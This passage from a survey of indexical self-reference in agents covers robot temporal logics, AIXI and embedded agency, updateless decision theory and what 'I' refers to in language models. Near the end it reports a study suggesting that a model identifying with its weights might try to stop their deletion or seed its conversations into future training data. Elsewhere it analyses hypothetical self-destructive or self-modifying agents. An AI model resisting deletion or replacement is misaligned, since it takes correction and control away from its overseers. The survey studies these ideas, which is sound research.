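Before sensing, the indices that are possible for ROB put it on many different squares. Sensing a pyramid rules out every index at which the agent's square has none. Because the map has only one pyramid, at (8, 2), the remaining indices all put the agent there. If the map had two pyramids, sensing would leave two possible positions.

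The conclusion `here = (8, 2)` connects an objective description of a place to ROB's own position, just as a bridging belief connects an objective description of a robot to ROB itself. Stating the inference requires a language that can express both objective knowledge and knowledge relative to ROB. Once ROB knows its position, it can work out which way it is facing by recognising landmarks whose directions from one another it knows. It can then use the map to plan a route to another object.

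*Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (Lespérance and Levesque, 1995) gives a longer account of the theory. *The Situation Calculus with Sensing and Indexical Knowledge* (Scherl, Levesque and Lespérance, 1995) applies the idea to the situation calculus, an older logic for describing how actions change the world.

The theory doesn't specify what a robot should store in its memory. `Know` describes the robot's knowledge from outside, as a set of indices that may be infinite. It also implies that the robot knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is more than any program could work out. A program has a finite list of sentences, and some of them may become false while it is still reasoning.

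### Is an inner "I" indexical at all?

In *Now* (2012), Haythem Ismail argues that the internal language in which a robot stores its sentences needs no indexical terms, even though acting rationally depends on context. He first reduces most indexicals to "I" and "now", so that "here" becomes "the location of I now" and "today" becomes "the day of now". He then argues that an inner "I" is not indexical.

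Ismail starts from Kaplan's character rule, by which "I" in a public language refers to whoever says it. An internal language is private to one agent, which uses it only for thinking. Its "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, which is always that agent. Ismail therefore treats the inner "I" as an ordinary constant, like a name, except that it has a special connection to action. Millikan reached much the same conclusion about her inner name for herself, and Ismail says he partly follows her.

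Unlike "I", the word "now" changes its reference even in a private language, because thinking takes time and a later thought has a later "now". *Temporal indexicals are essential* similarly argues that the decisive case for essential indexicals is about times rather than agents.

Ismail's treatment of "I" is closer to Lespérance and Levesque's than it seems. If a god in Lewis's example used Ismail's language, its knowledge base could contain every true sentence without "I" but neither `I = A` nor `I = B`. "I" would then refer to A in some interpretations of those sentences and to B in others. An interpretation that assigns a referent to "I" is in effect a world with one individual marked, so both approaches can represent that the god does not know whether it is A or B. Ismail's approach is simpler to program because ordinary rules for equality can handle `I = A`.

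### The fire alarm and the walk light

Ismail distinguishes two uses of "now". In "it is now raining", the word just marks the present. On a door note that reads "I am not in now", it refers to the time when someone reads the note. An agent needs something like these notes to remind itself what to do later, such as leave the building when the fire alarm sounds.

Ismail and Shapiro (2000), in *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, show how difficult it is to write that reminder down. Their agent, Cassie, ran on a mobile robot in one version and in a simulated bomb-disposal robot in another. Suppose it has this rule:

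- For any time *t*, when the alarm sounds at *t*, leave the building.

If somebody tells Cassie that the alarm sounded yesterday, the rule applies and Cassie leaves, even though there is no danger. Replacing *t* with the name of the current time does not help, because that name will soon refer to a past time.

The rule could also require `Now(t)`, meaning that *t* is the current time. But Cassie also has to remember the past, so it would need to store statements such as "at *t*₀, the current time was *t*₀". These remain true and would trigger the rule again. If Cassie deleted them, it would lose correct beliefs about the past. Reports of other people's beliefs cause a similar problem. If John believes at noon that it is noon, an undated record of his belief will be misleading by one o'clock.

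Ismail and Shapiro's solution omits the time from the rule. The rule is just to leave when the alarm sounds, and the program inserts the current time whenever it checks whether the rule applies.

Ismail and Shapiro also describe a problem that arises when checking takes time. Cassie wants to cross the street if the walk light is on at *t*₁. It turns its cameras and sees that the light is on, but by then the time is *t*₂. The condition was about *t*₁, so Cassie does not cross. Ismail and Shapiro propose giving an agent several nested "nows" of different lengths, just as "I am now working on my PhD" covers more time than "I am now sitting in my office". They present this only as a sketch, because Cassie would have to assume that the light was already on before it looked.

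### A pointer to the present

Ismail's 2012 paper develops the solution for the fire alarm into a full design based on an existing robot architecture with three layers. The top layer contains the robot's beliefs as sentences in an ordinary logic with the constant `I` and names for particular times. The middle layer contains the routines for basic actions and the variable `NOW`, whose value is the name of the current time. Ismail writes this value as `*NOW`. The bottom layer runs the sensors and motors.

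The variable `NOW` is a pointer and never appears in a belief. As time passes, the program changes the pointer's value but not the existing beliefs, so the robot keeps a record of what was true at earlier times.

Ismail connects beliefs to actions with directives. `Whenever(s, a)` means that the robot should do *a* whenever it comes to believe that *s* holds at the current time. Two rules do most of the work:

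- If the knowledge base contains `Holds(s, *NOW)`, the robot has the directive `Whenever(s, a)` and no other action is waiting, schedule *a*.
- If the next scheduled action is a basic one, start its routine, record that `I` did it and move `NOW` to a new, later time.

He applies them to Perry's shopper, who has the directive `Whenever(Messy(I), FixIt)`. In the table, *c*₁ is a name for Perry, who wrote the paper on the essential indexical, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the shopper's names for the three times.

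| Clock | `*NOW` | Relevant beliefs | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *t*₁ | My name is Perry | No |
| 12:01 | *t*₂ | *c*₁ is making a mess at *t*₂, and *c*₁ wrote the paper | No |
| 12:02 | *t*₃ | `I = c₁`, so I am making a mess at *t*₃ | Yes |

At 12:01, the shopper has a true belief about himself under a description, but the directive requires a belief about `I`. At 12:02, he adds the bridging belief `I = c₁`. Assuming the mess has continued, he infers `Holds(Messy(I), t₃)` by ordinary logic. Because *t*₃ is the value of `NOW`, the program schedules `FixIt`. The clock readings make no difference here, but they would if he had decided to clean up at 12:05.

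The constant `I` has the same role here as the token "JP-B4" in Anderson and Perlis's robot. Ismail does not explain how the shopper comes to believe `I = c₁`, so his design still needs a source for that belief, such as a self-specific channel.

Ismail proves that a robot following his rules will carry out its directives correctly if basic actions take no time and always succeed. The rules also require the robot to draw every possible conclusion from its beliefs before it acts. Real programs cannot do this because even a few sentences can have infinitely many consequences. A builder would have to limit how long the robot reasons.

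### Active logic

Active logic takes this limit into account. It grew out of step logic, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis developed in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990) for agents that have to reason in real time. The program draws conclusions one step at a time, and the current time advances with every step. According to *On the reasoning of real world agents*, one of the original motivations was reasoning about an approaching deadline.

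Two of its rules govern what happens between step *i* and step *i* + 1:

- From `Now(i)` at step *i*, conclude `Now(i+1)` at step *i* + 1.
- Carry over any other sentence from step *i*, unless the knowledge base contains its negation.

`Now(i)` itself does not carry over to the next step. Suppose a robot has to finish a delivery by step 100, and the trip takes 20 steps. An ordinary planner might still be comparing routes at step 90, because its logic has no sentence that changes while it thinks. An active-logic robot has `Now(80)` in its knowledge base at step 80, and a rule can make it stop planning and leave.

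*Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second. In its approach, a program keeps current inferences in working memory and moves them to a long-term history at the next step. This partly answers Ismail and Shapiro's worry about forgetting, since the program can drop `Now(80)` from working memory and still have a record of it.

Counting inference steps also means treating thinking as one of the agent's actions. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* argues that planning is an action, and that many tasks require an agent to recognise itself as a reasoner. In *Thinking takes time*, Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis gave a version of active logic in which each step of reasoning takes time. They used it to address the unrealistic assumption that agents know every consequence of what they know.

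### Ismail's four criteria

Ismail compares treatments of "now" using four criteria:

1. The treatment should cover both marking the present and leaving reminders.
2. It should represent the passage of time.
3. Keeping up with time should take as little computation as possible.
4. It should not require assumptions about time or the agent that have no other justification.

| Treatment | Both uses of "now" | Passage of time | Little computation | No unjustified assumptions |
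|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense logic, with operators for past and future | Marks the present only | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Lespérance and Levesque | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Active logic | No explicit treatment of reminders | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ismail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are Ismail's own verdicts, and his design is the only one that meets all four of his criteria.

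He agrees that Lespérance and Levesque's term `now` works well for reminders. Using the notation of their 1994 paper, *An Argument for Indexical Representations in Temporal Reasoning*, he writes a plan for crossing the street:

`if(At(now, WALKLIGHTON), CROSS, noOp)`

In this plan, `now` refers to whatever time the agent carries it out, and `noOp` means doing nothing.

Beliefs such as "it is raining now" cause difficulty because they may become false as time passes. Lespérance and Levesque suggest storing "it is raining at *t*₅" together with `now = t₅`, so that only the equation has to change. Ismail replies that the rules for equality would then need special restrictions. Without them, a program could infer "it is raining now" from the two stored sentences and store that too. When the equation changes to `now = t₆`, the program would be left believing that it is raining at *t*₆, although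 the rain may have stopped.

He also finds it unnatural that the old equation should disappear from the agent's beliefs. But replacing the equation has the same effect as changing the value of his pointer. His design does have a practical advantage, because the rules of inference have no access to the pointer and so the agent can't use them to copy it into a lasting belief.

He objects that active logic uses whole numbers for times. If one event happened at step 40 and another at step 41, the robot cannot later record that a third happened between them. This would matter to a robot that learns about the past from people, who do not time events by its inference steps. A builder could avoid the problem by using whole numbers only for the robot's own clock and naming past times in some other way.

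A rule with the condition "the alarm sounds at *i* and `Now(i)`" seems sufficient for reminders in active logic. A report about yesterday's alarm would not trigger the rule, because yesterday's `Now(i)` is no longer in working memory.

### One program on two machines

Ismail's argument that "I" is a constant works only if the internal language is private to a single agent. People's thoughts plausibly meet this condition, but a program can run on two machines at once. Suppose two robots, Left and Right, both run his design with the directive `Whenever(Leaking(I), GoToShop)`.

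If each robot has its own knowledge base, the argument holds. `I` refers to Left in every sentence that Left stores and to Right in every sentence that Right stores.

If the engineer copies Left's knowledge base into Right to save Right from learning everything again, some of the copied sentences can become false. For example, "I picked up the box at *t*₅" was true in Left but is false in Right, where `I` refers to Right. A belief can change its truth value when it moves to another agent, just as "it is raining now" can when it is kept until another time. To avoid this, the engineer would have to replace `I` with `Left` in every such sentence before copying.

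Now suppose both robots read from and write to one shared knowledge base. Left starts leaking, and its sensor adds `Leaking(I)`. Both robots find the sentence, apply the directive and leave for the shop. The stored sentence has two thinkers, so the rule that `I` refers to "the thinker of the thought" no longer gives a single referent, and `I` is indexical after all.

Extending Ismail's own treatment of "now" could fix this problem. Each robot's middle layer could contain a second pointer, `SELF`, serving the same purpose as the stored value `my_id` in the warehouse robots. Left's sensor would add `Leaking(Left)` to the shared knowledge base. The directive would no longer mention `I`, because each robot's program would insert the value of `SELF` when checking the directive, as it already does with `NOW`. A robot needs a pointer for the time because it uses the same knowledge base at many times,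 and it needs one for itself if it shares that knowledge base with other robots.

Lespérance and Levesque's logic can describe the shared arrangement without changes, because each index includes an agent as well as a time. `LEAKING` is true at (*w*, Left, *t*) and false at (*w*, Right, *t*), regardless of what the robots store.

But someone still has to decide what counts as an agent. If an engineer treats the program as a single agent with two bodies, `I` again has one referent, the whole system. `Leaking(I)` would then be true if either body had a leak, and the program would need a separate name for each body to send the right one to the shop.

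## How does an agent find itself in a model of the world seen from outside?

Theorists who define rational agents mathematically can place the agent outside the world it models, so that it never has to find itself there. Alternatively, they can describe the whole world in the third person, including the agent's hardware, but then they need a way to connect this description to what the agent senses and does.

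### An agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to maximise reward, stands outside its world. At each step *t* it sends out an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. It does not know its environment, so it considers every program that could turn its actions into percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a formula for its choice at step *k*, which can be written as

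`a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))`

Here *m* is the last step, and the final sum covers every program *q* that outputs the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ when given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The formula works as follows:

1. Keep only the programs that reproduce all the percepts so far.
2. Give each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program of 20 bits counts four times as much as one of 22.
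3. For each possible action, average the total future reward using these weights, assuming that every later action will also be the best available.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

This exchange builds in a first-person standpoint. If AIXI controlled a warehouse robot, the percept "oil" could only come from that robot's sensor, and the action "drive forward" could only turn that robot's wheels, so AIXI would need no token for itself. It could still learn that a certain body moves when it acts, because *q* might simulate a warehouse with that body in it. But the process that chooses the actions is not an object in the simulated warehouse. The actions reach the simulation from outside, like button presses in a video game, a comparison that *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also uses.

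AIXI cannot include itself in its model of the world, because all its hypotheses are programs and no program can carry out its calculation exactly. For the same reason, if the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the true environment is not among the hypotheses that AIXI considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Computable approximations of AIXI have a related difficulty. A commenter on the post *Where do selfish values come from?* says that they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves properly.

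### The anvil

Rob Bensinger used AIXI to illustrate what can go wrong with this design in a series of posts on naturalized induction. This is his term for the problem of how an agent that is itself a physical process should form beliefs about the world. Suppose AIXI's calculations ran on a computer in the warehouse, and it could drop an anvil on that computer. Its hypotheses predict percepts, so it can consider what it might see after the anvil lands. But none of them can represent the anvil destroying the process that chooses its actions, so AIXI might drop the anvil just to find out what happens.

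The fault is visible in the formula, where each later `max` assumes that the agent will still choose the best action. Suppose the anvil missed the robot's sensors and motors but crushed half of the planning computer's memory. The robot would plan badly from then on, but AIXI would have evaluated the drop as if all its later choices would be perfect. For the same reason, it would find no benefit in having more memory installed.

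AIXI's mathematics does allow percepts to stop. Wyeth and Hutter note that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one, because the interaction may end. In the formula above, a program that stops before step *m* adds nothing to the sum, so an early end counts the same as a total reward of zero. If AIXI came to expect anvils to end its percepts, it would avoid them when it otherwise expected a positive total reward, and might seek them out when it expected a negative one.

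The agent would have trouble learning that an anvil would destroy it, because it cannot try something else after being destroyed. Smaller accidents, such as a falling box that dims its camera, might teach it that falling objects reduce its reward. That could be enough to keep it away from anvils in practice, though it would still not model what an anvil would do to its reasoning.

### Bridging hypotheses

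A builder could instead write the whole world model in the third person. It might record the position and condition of every object in the warehouse, including the computer that runs the model. The model could then represent an anvil hitting that computer like any other event. But nothing in such a model is marked as the agent's own percept, so the agent cannot check the model against its sensors until something links the two.

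Bensinger's post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls this link a "bridge rule". In its example, the model contains tiles while the sensory stream contains colours, and the agent needs a rule for comparing them. A bridging hypothesis is a bridge rule that the agent treats as uncertain and can revise in light of evidence.

Let *w* be a third-person description of the world and *b* a bridging hypothesis. If the agent starts by treating them as independent, then after a percept *e* it should believe each pair in proportion to

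*P*(*w*) × *P*(*b*) × *P*(*e* | *w*, *b*).

Suppose exactly one of two robots, A and B, is leaking, and the agent does not know which robot its percepts come from. There are four possibilities, since either robot could be leaking and either robot's sensor could be the source. If the agent receives the percept "oil" and the sensors are reliable, two possibilities remain. Either A is leaking and the percepts come from A, or B is leaking and the percepts come from B. The agent still does not know which robot it is, but in both cases the robot that needs repair is the one whose sensor it is reading.

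In these terms, Lewis's two gods know *w* completely but have no percept that favours one *b* over another. A bridging hypothesis is also more detailed than the belief "I am robot A", because it specifies which physical states carry the percepts. If a technician adds a second camera to robot A, the agent is still robot A but needs a new bridging hypothesis. A bridging hypothesis that refers to a particular sensor chip can predict that crushing the chip will end the percepts.

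Bridges can be too flexible, however. A large enough simulated world might run every possible computation, so any sequence of percepts would occur somewhere in it, and a complicated bridge could locate that sequence. The agent would then have a model that fitted all its evidence but predicted nothing. To prevent this, the builder has to penalise complicated bridges as well as complicated worlds.

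### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem using two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can hold every possible version of the game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

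Emmy cannot store an exact model of her world, because it would have to include an exact model of her, which would be as big as she is. Her model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still being built, by builders who will look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Emmy's choices are also facts about the environment, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick the best of several actions when only one will ever happen. *Embedded Agency* surveys these obstacles but proposes no design that overcomes them, so it offers no finished replacement for "I".

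*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) offers a formal definition. It first lets the agent share its storage with the environment, so that the environment can read and change the agent's memory. It then has the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the agent in the most extreme version is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. This framework can easily represent an anvil as any process that overwrites those bits.

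This approach uses the agent's location in the world in place of "I", but only the theorist knows that location. Orseau and Ring set out to measure the intelligence of an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant object that the measure relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. A robot cannot look at reality from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

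### Putting AIXI back into the world

Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that nothing in the environment explains. Joint AIXI treats the whole history, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂ and so on, as a single sequence that one unknown process produces, so it learns from its own actions as well as its percepts. For example, if a robot's program makes it brake whenever the motor overheats, braking is evidence that the motor is hot.

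When Joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to processes that would have produced that action, so it evaluates the action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

Treating actions this way can make an easy environment hard to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the percepts as a whole falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. Rescaling the joint predictor's probabilities to add up to one at each step lets it learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts.

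The failure occurs only for action sequences that are chosen to defeat the predictor and that no program could produce. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Even joint AIXI does not have to find itself entirely from scratch, because actions and percepts alternate in the history and it knows which positions are its own actions.

They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It adds an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also builds on self-prediction and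 applies it to learning among several agents.

Reflective AIXI avoids the learning problems that Wyeth and Hutter prove for joint AIXI, and a program can approximate it more accurately the longer the program runs. But Reflective AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, which they regard as a serious limitation. An agent with unlimited computing power has no obvious use for a faster processor, so the theory does not make clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

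### Which computations is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* replaces bridging hypotheses with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. Each hypothesis in the framework covers both physical states and the results of computations. Roughly speaking, the transform uses a hypothesis to work out which computations the physical universe is executing. An agent that knows its own source code can then locate itself wherever the universe runs that code.

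Suppose a program *S* determines how the wheels of robots A and B turn, based on their sensor readings. If *S* had given a different output for the reading "oil", the wheels of a leaking robot would have turned differently. This dependence makes it true that the robot runs *S*. A poster of the source code on the warehouse wall would not count as running *S*, since nothing about the poster would change with the program's output.

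For this to work, the theory needs infra-Bayesian agents, which represent uncertainty with sets of probability distributions and so can leave the result of a computation open without giving it a definite probability. An ordinary Bayesian assigns a single probability to each possibility and is certain of every mathematical truth, so it would know what *S* outputs, and asking what would differ if the output were different would make no sense. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would also imply that more or less every program is always running.

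In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors says the strongest objection to the theory is that its "monotonicity principle" conflicts with human preferences. Under this principle, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. It therefore cannot regard any experience as worse than no experience at all, though many people think some are. The author says every known solution requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

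### Choosing what a program outputs

In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent also represents itself as a program. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that has its own source code *S* and a string *X* containing all its memories and sensor data. It chooses an output *Y* by working out what would follow if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program *P* that runs the agent's program, *S*, as a subroutine, possibly in several places. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, then every part of *P* that runs *S* on *X* gets *Y*, and so does every part that runs another program whose output always matches that of *S*. The agent predicts how *P* would run for each possible *Y* and returns the *Y* that leads to the outcome it most prefers. It can refer to its own code through quining, a technique for writing a program that contains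 a complete description of itself.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not discard possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrates this with a game in which the agent starts with $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only that case will refuse. A UDT agent considers both cases. Paying on heads leaves it with an average of (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays.

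UDT treats copies in the same way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "You're all your copies at once." An agent does not have to guess which copy it is, because it only needs to know what would happen if all of them gave the same output.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version, in which the agent chooses a complete rule *f* that assigns an output to every possible input. The value of a rule is

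EU(*f*) = Σ_*E* *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent uses *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it. The agent finds the best rule *f*\* before looking at its input, then receives *X* and returns *f*\*(*X*).

This agent can represent the anvil. A commenter on Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* explains that the agent would predict the loss of a physical structure that depends on its output. It would then choose a different action unless it had very strange preferences.

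Another commenter there argues that UDT makes special bridging hypotheses unnecessary. An agent already needs to use mathematics to predict physical systems, for example that a computer searching for a counterexample to a theorem will not find one. Predicting what a robot running *S* will do is the same kind of problem. A critic replies that this does not explain how the agent should recognise processes equivalent to itself, or what it should do when it gets a new sensor. If a technician connects a microphone to a robot that was designed without one, something has to determine which events in its memory now count as input.

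### Two robots and one leak

An invented example can show how far a third-person self-description goes. Robots A and B both run program *S*. Exactly one of them is leaking oil, and each is equally likely to be the one. A trip to the repair shop costs 1, and an unrepaired leak costs 10. The program's goal is to minimise the robots' combined cost. It has a complete third-person account of the situation, except for which robot is leaking.

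If the robots have no sensors, they receive the same input, so *S* gives both the same output. The cost is 2 if both go and 10 if both stay, so the best shared policy is for both to go.

Letting the robots toss coins does not help. If each goes with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected cost is 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = 1, where it equals 2. A lottery that always sends exactly one robot would have an expected cost of 1 + 10 × ½ = 6, because one robot makes the trip and half the time it is the wrong one.

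Now give each robot a reliable oil sensor. The input is "oil" in the leaking robot and "dry" in the other, so there are four rules without any randomness:

| Rule | Cost from leaking robot | Cost from dry robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always go | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go if "oil" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go if "dry" | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The program chooses "go if 'oil'", and only the leaking robot leaves. The robots need an input that differs between them and depends on the leak. The sensor provides this, so the leaking robot doesn't need the belief "I am robot A", which would help only with a report of which robot was leaking, and it doesn't need the report either. The lottery also gives the robots different inputs, but those inputs don't depend on the leak.

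The sensor doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses a leak with probability ε but never gives a false alarm, "go if 'oil'" has an expected cost of (1 − ε) + 10ε, or 1 + 9ε. This is less than 2 as long as ε is below 1/9. With a worse sensor, the program should send both robots.

A radio message that robot A is leaking would not reduce the cost by itself, because both robots would receive it. If each robot also had its own name stored in `my_id`, like the warehouse robots, their inputs would differ and the message would bring the cost down to 1.

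Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot with an identical copy should act as if its decisions were "steering both robots at once". The calculation assumes that it should, because *S* evaluates each rule as one that both robots follow. But each robot's sensor still has to feed that robot's run of *S*, and the output has to reach that robot's motors. The description of the world can include these connections, but someone has to install them. In this example, a third-person self-description is enough for a robot to act on when the robot also has these connections to its own sensor and motors. The constant `I` in Ismail's design also depended on such connections.

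### Goals that mention "me"

The robots in this example share one goal, the lowest total cost. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how to design an agent that cares about itself more than others, and describes three ways to do it:

- Define the goal in terms of the agent's own percepts, as in AIXI.
- Give the agent a fixed goal about the world that includes a detailed description of itself.
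- Let the goal change with experience, so that the agent starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations.

The detailed description avoids "me", but Dai points out that people are not born with such descriptions in their brains. Using a description is even more awkward when two robots share a program, because if it picks out robot A, robot B will also work for robot A's benefit.

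The other two designs can make an agent disagree with its own later copies. In Dai's example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, because it will become both copies. Afterwards, the copy cares only about its own pleasure and takes the one unit. The egoist would therefore want to change its values before being copied.

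A commenter suggests that an agent can refer to itself with a pointer, without a detailed description. The commenter compares this pointer to a number that gives the position of data on a computer's disk. The number still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it refers to different data if someone copies the number to another computer. A goal that uses such a pointer would let each robot look after itself. It would also produce Dai's conflict, because after copying, the same goal would be about a different agent in each copy.

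UDT's formula has no place for such a pointer. The value *U*(*E*) depends only on the history *E*, which is the same whichever robot is doing the calculation. The agent can value one copy more than another, but the difference has to be fixed in advance and can't change when the agent learns which copy it is. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows some selfishness, since its agents can care only about their own observations, but they value all their coexisting copies equally. Neither theory gives an agent the ordinary human preference for itself over an identical copy.

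### The five-and-ten problem

The two-robot calculation compares four rules, although the program will follow only one of them. Someone outside the problem can easily compare them by imagining different programs in the robots. An agent that reasons about its own source code may find this much harder, because it might work out what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

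In their example, `A` is the agent and `U` is the universe, which pays the agent whatever it takes:

```
A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and
         if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if there is a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                       return 10

U():
    return A()
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it looks as if it should take the $10, since there should be no proof that taking $5 pays more. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

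Let *P* be the statement "if `A() = 5` then `U() = 5`, and if `A() = 10` then `U() = 0`". The argument is:

1. Suppose *P* is provable. With enough time, the agent will find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will return 5, and the universe will pay 5. The first half of *P* is therefore true.
3. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
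4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this argument itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, its description of itself is accurate, and more time to think would not help. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and that statement is true only because it doesn't take the $10.

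The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 gives that action a probability of zero, so it would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected payment from taking it. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be disastrous.

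The *Updateless Decision Theory* entry on the Alignment Forum states that a UDT agent does not know its own actions in all possible worlds, since the point of the calculation is to derive them. A full version of the theory therefore needs an account of how to reason about a program's output before running it. In a 2009 post, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that does this, but leaves open how to build one.

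Forcing the agent to take a random action occasionally would let it learn from experience what it gets by taking the $10, as long as it could not predict when this would happen. But random actions can have different consequences from predictable ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a single random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing pays. If it then adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see the policy in its code and not hire it.

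## What does "I" refer to in a language model, and does the model act on facts about itself?

Unlike an updateless agent, a language model doesn't start with its own source code to determine what it counts as itself. Researchers therefore have to decide what "itself" refers to before testing whether the model acts on facts about itself.

### Four things that "I" could pick out

For a language model, at least four things could be the agent that "I" refers to under Kaplan's rule:

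- the weights, which many conversations use at once;
- the instance, a single running process;
- the conversation, whose text an operator can save and load into another process;
- the character, such as a named assistant, which an operator can move to different weights.

Suppose a travel agency runs an assistant called Robin, which is halfway through booking a train ticket. The agency will end the process at five o'clock and load the saved conversation into a new process tomorrow. At the end of the month it will delete the weights and run Robin on another company's model. Robin has the instruction "Before you stop for good, finish every booking you have started."

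| What "I" and "you" pick out | Is "I stop for good at five" true? | What the instruction requires |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Yes | Book this ticket before five |
| The conversation | No, it continues tomorrow | Book this ticket before the conversation ends |
| The weights | No, they last until the end of the month | Finish the bookings from every conversation by then |
| The character | No, Robin has no end date | Finish the bookings from every conversation, with no deadline yet |

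If the last seats sell tonight, the customer is guaranteed a seat only under the first reading. The agency could avoid the problem by writing "finish this booking by five", which does not mention Robin. "This booking" refers to the right booking because the network receives the instruction in the same text as the customer's request.

*The Artificial Self* argues that a model's behaviour depends on which of these identities it adopts. A model that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone deleting them. One that identifies with its character might accept new weights but try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. Without such an instruction, many models follow cues from the user and the surrounding text.

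The right action for a chat model can also depend on how people use it. A person who suspects manipulation can refuse and explain why, but a chat model that does the same may help the manipulator. The user can often return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, knowing what gave the trick away, while the model has no record of the first attempt. To avoid this mistake, a model would have to know that users can reset chat models, apply that fact to its own conversation, and choose a less revealing reply.

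### Where "I am an AI" comes from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces models' statements about themselves back through their training. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training). Šekrst gave 40 test items to 66 pretraining checkpoints and to OLMo 2 after each of three later training stages, and collected about 90,000 continuations.

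Most of the continuations came from ten statements about inner life, each presented in five ways. One version was a direct question, such as "Are you conscious?" Another was a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question. In a third, the question came after a statement telling the model that it had no inner life.

Pythia's training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model contained a first-person statement by an AI, and Šekrst read them all and judged them accidental. The model usually continued the text as a human speaker, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

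The OLMo 2 base model, which has only been pretrained, had information about chatbots but did not normally write as one. Its pretraining text included chatbot transcripts, and 29 per cent of its continuations referred to an AI in the third person. First-person statements by an AI were much rarer, and 74 per cent of them came from the version with the story. Šekrst found that the ratio of continuations with first-person AI statements to those with third-person references to an AI was 0.058 for the finished base model and 1.95 for the released assistant.

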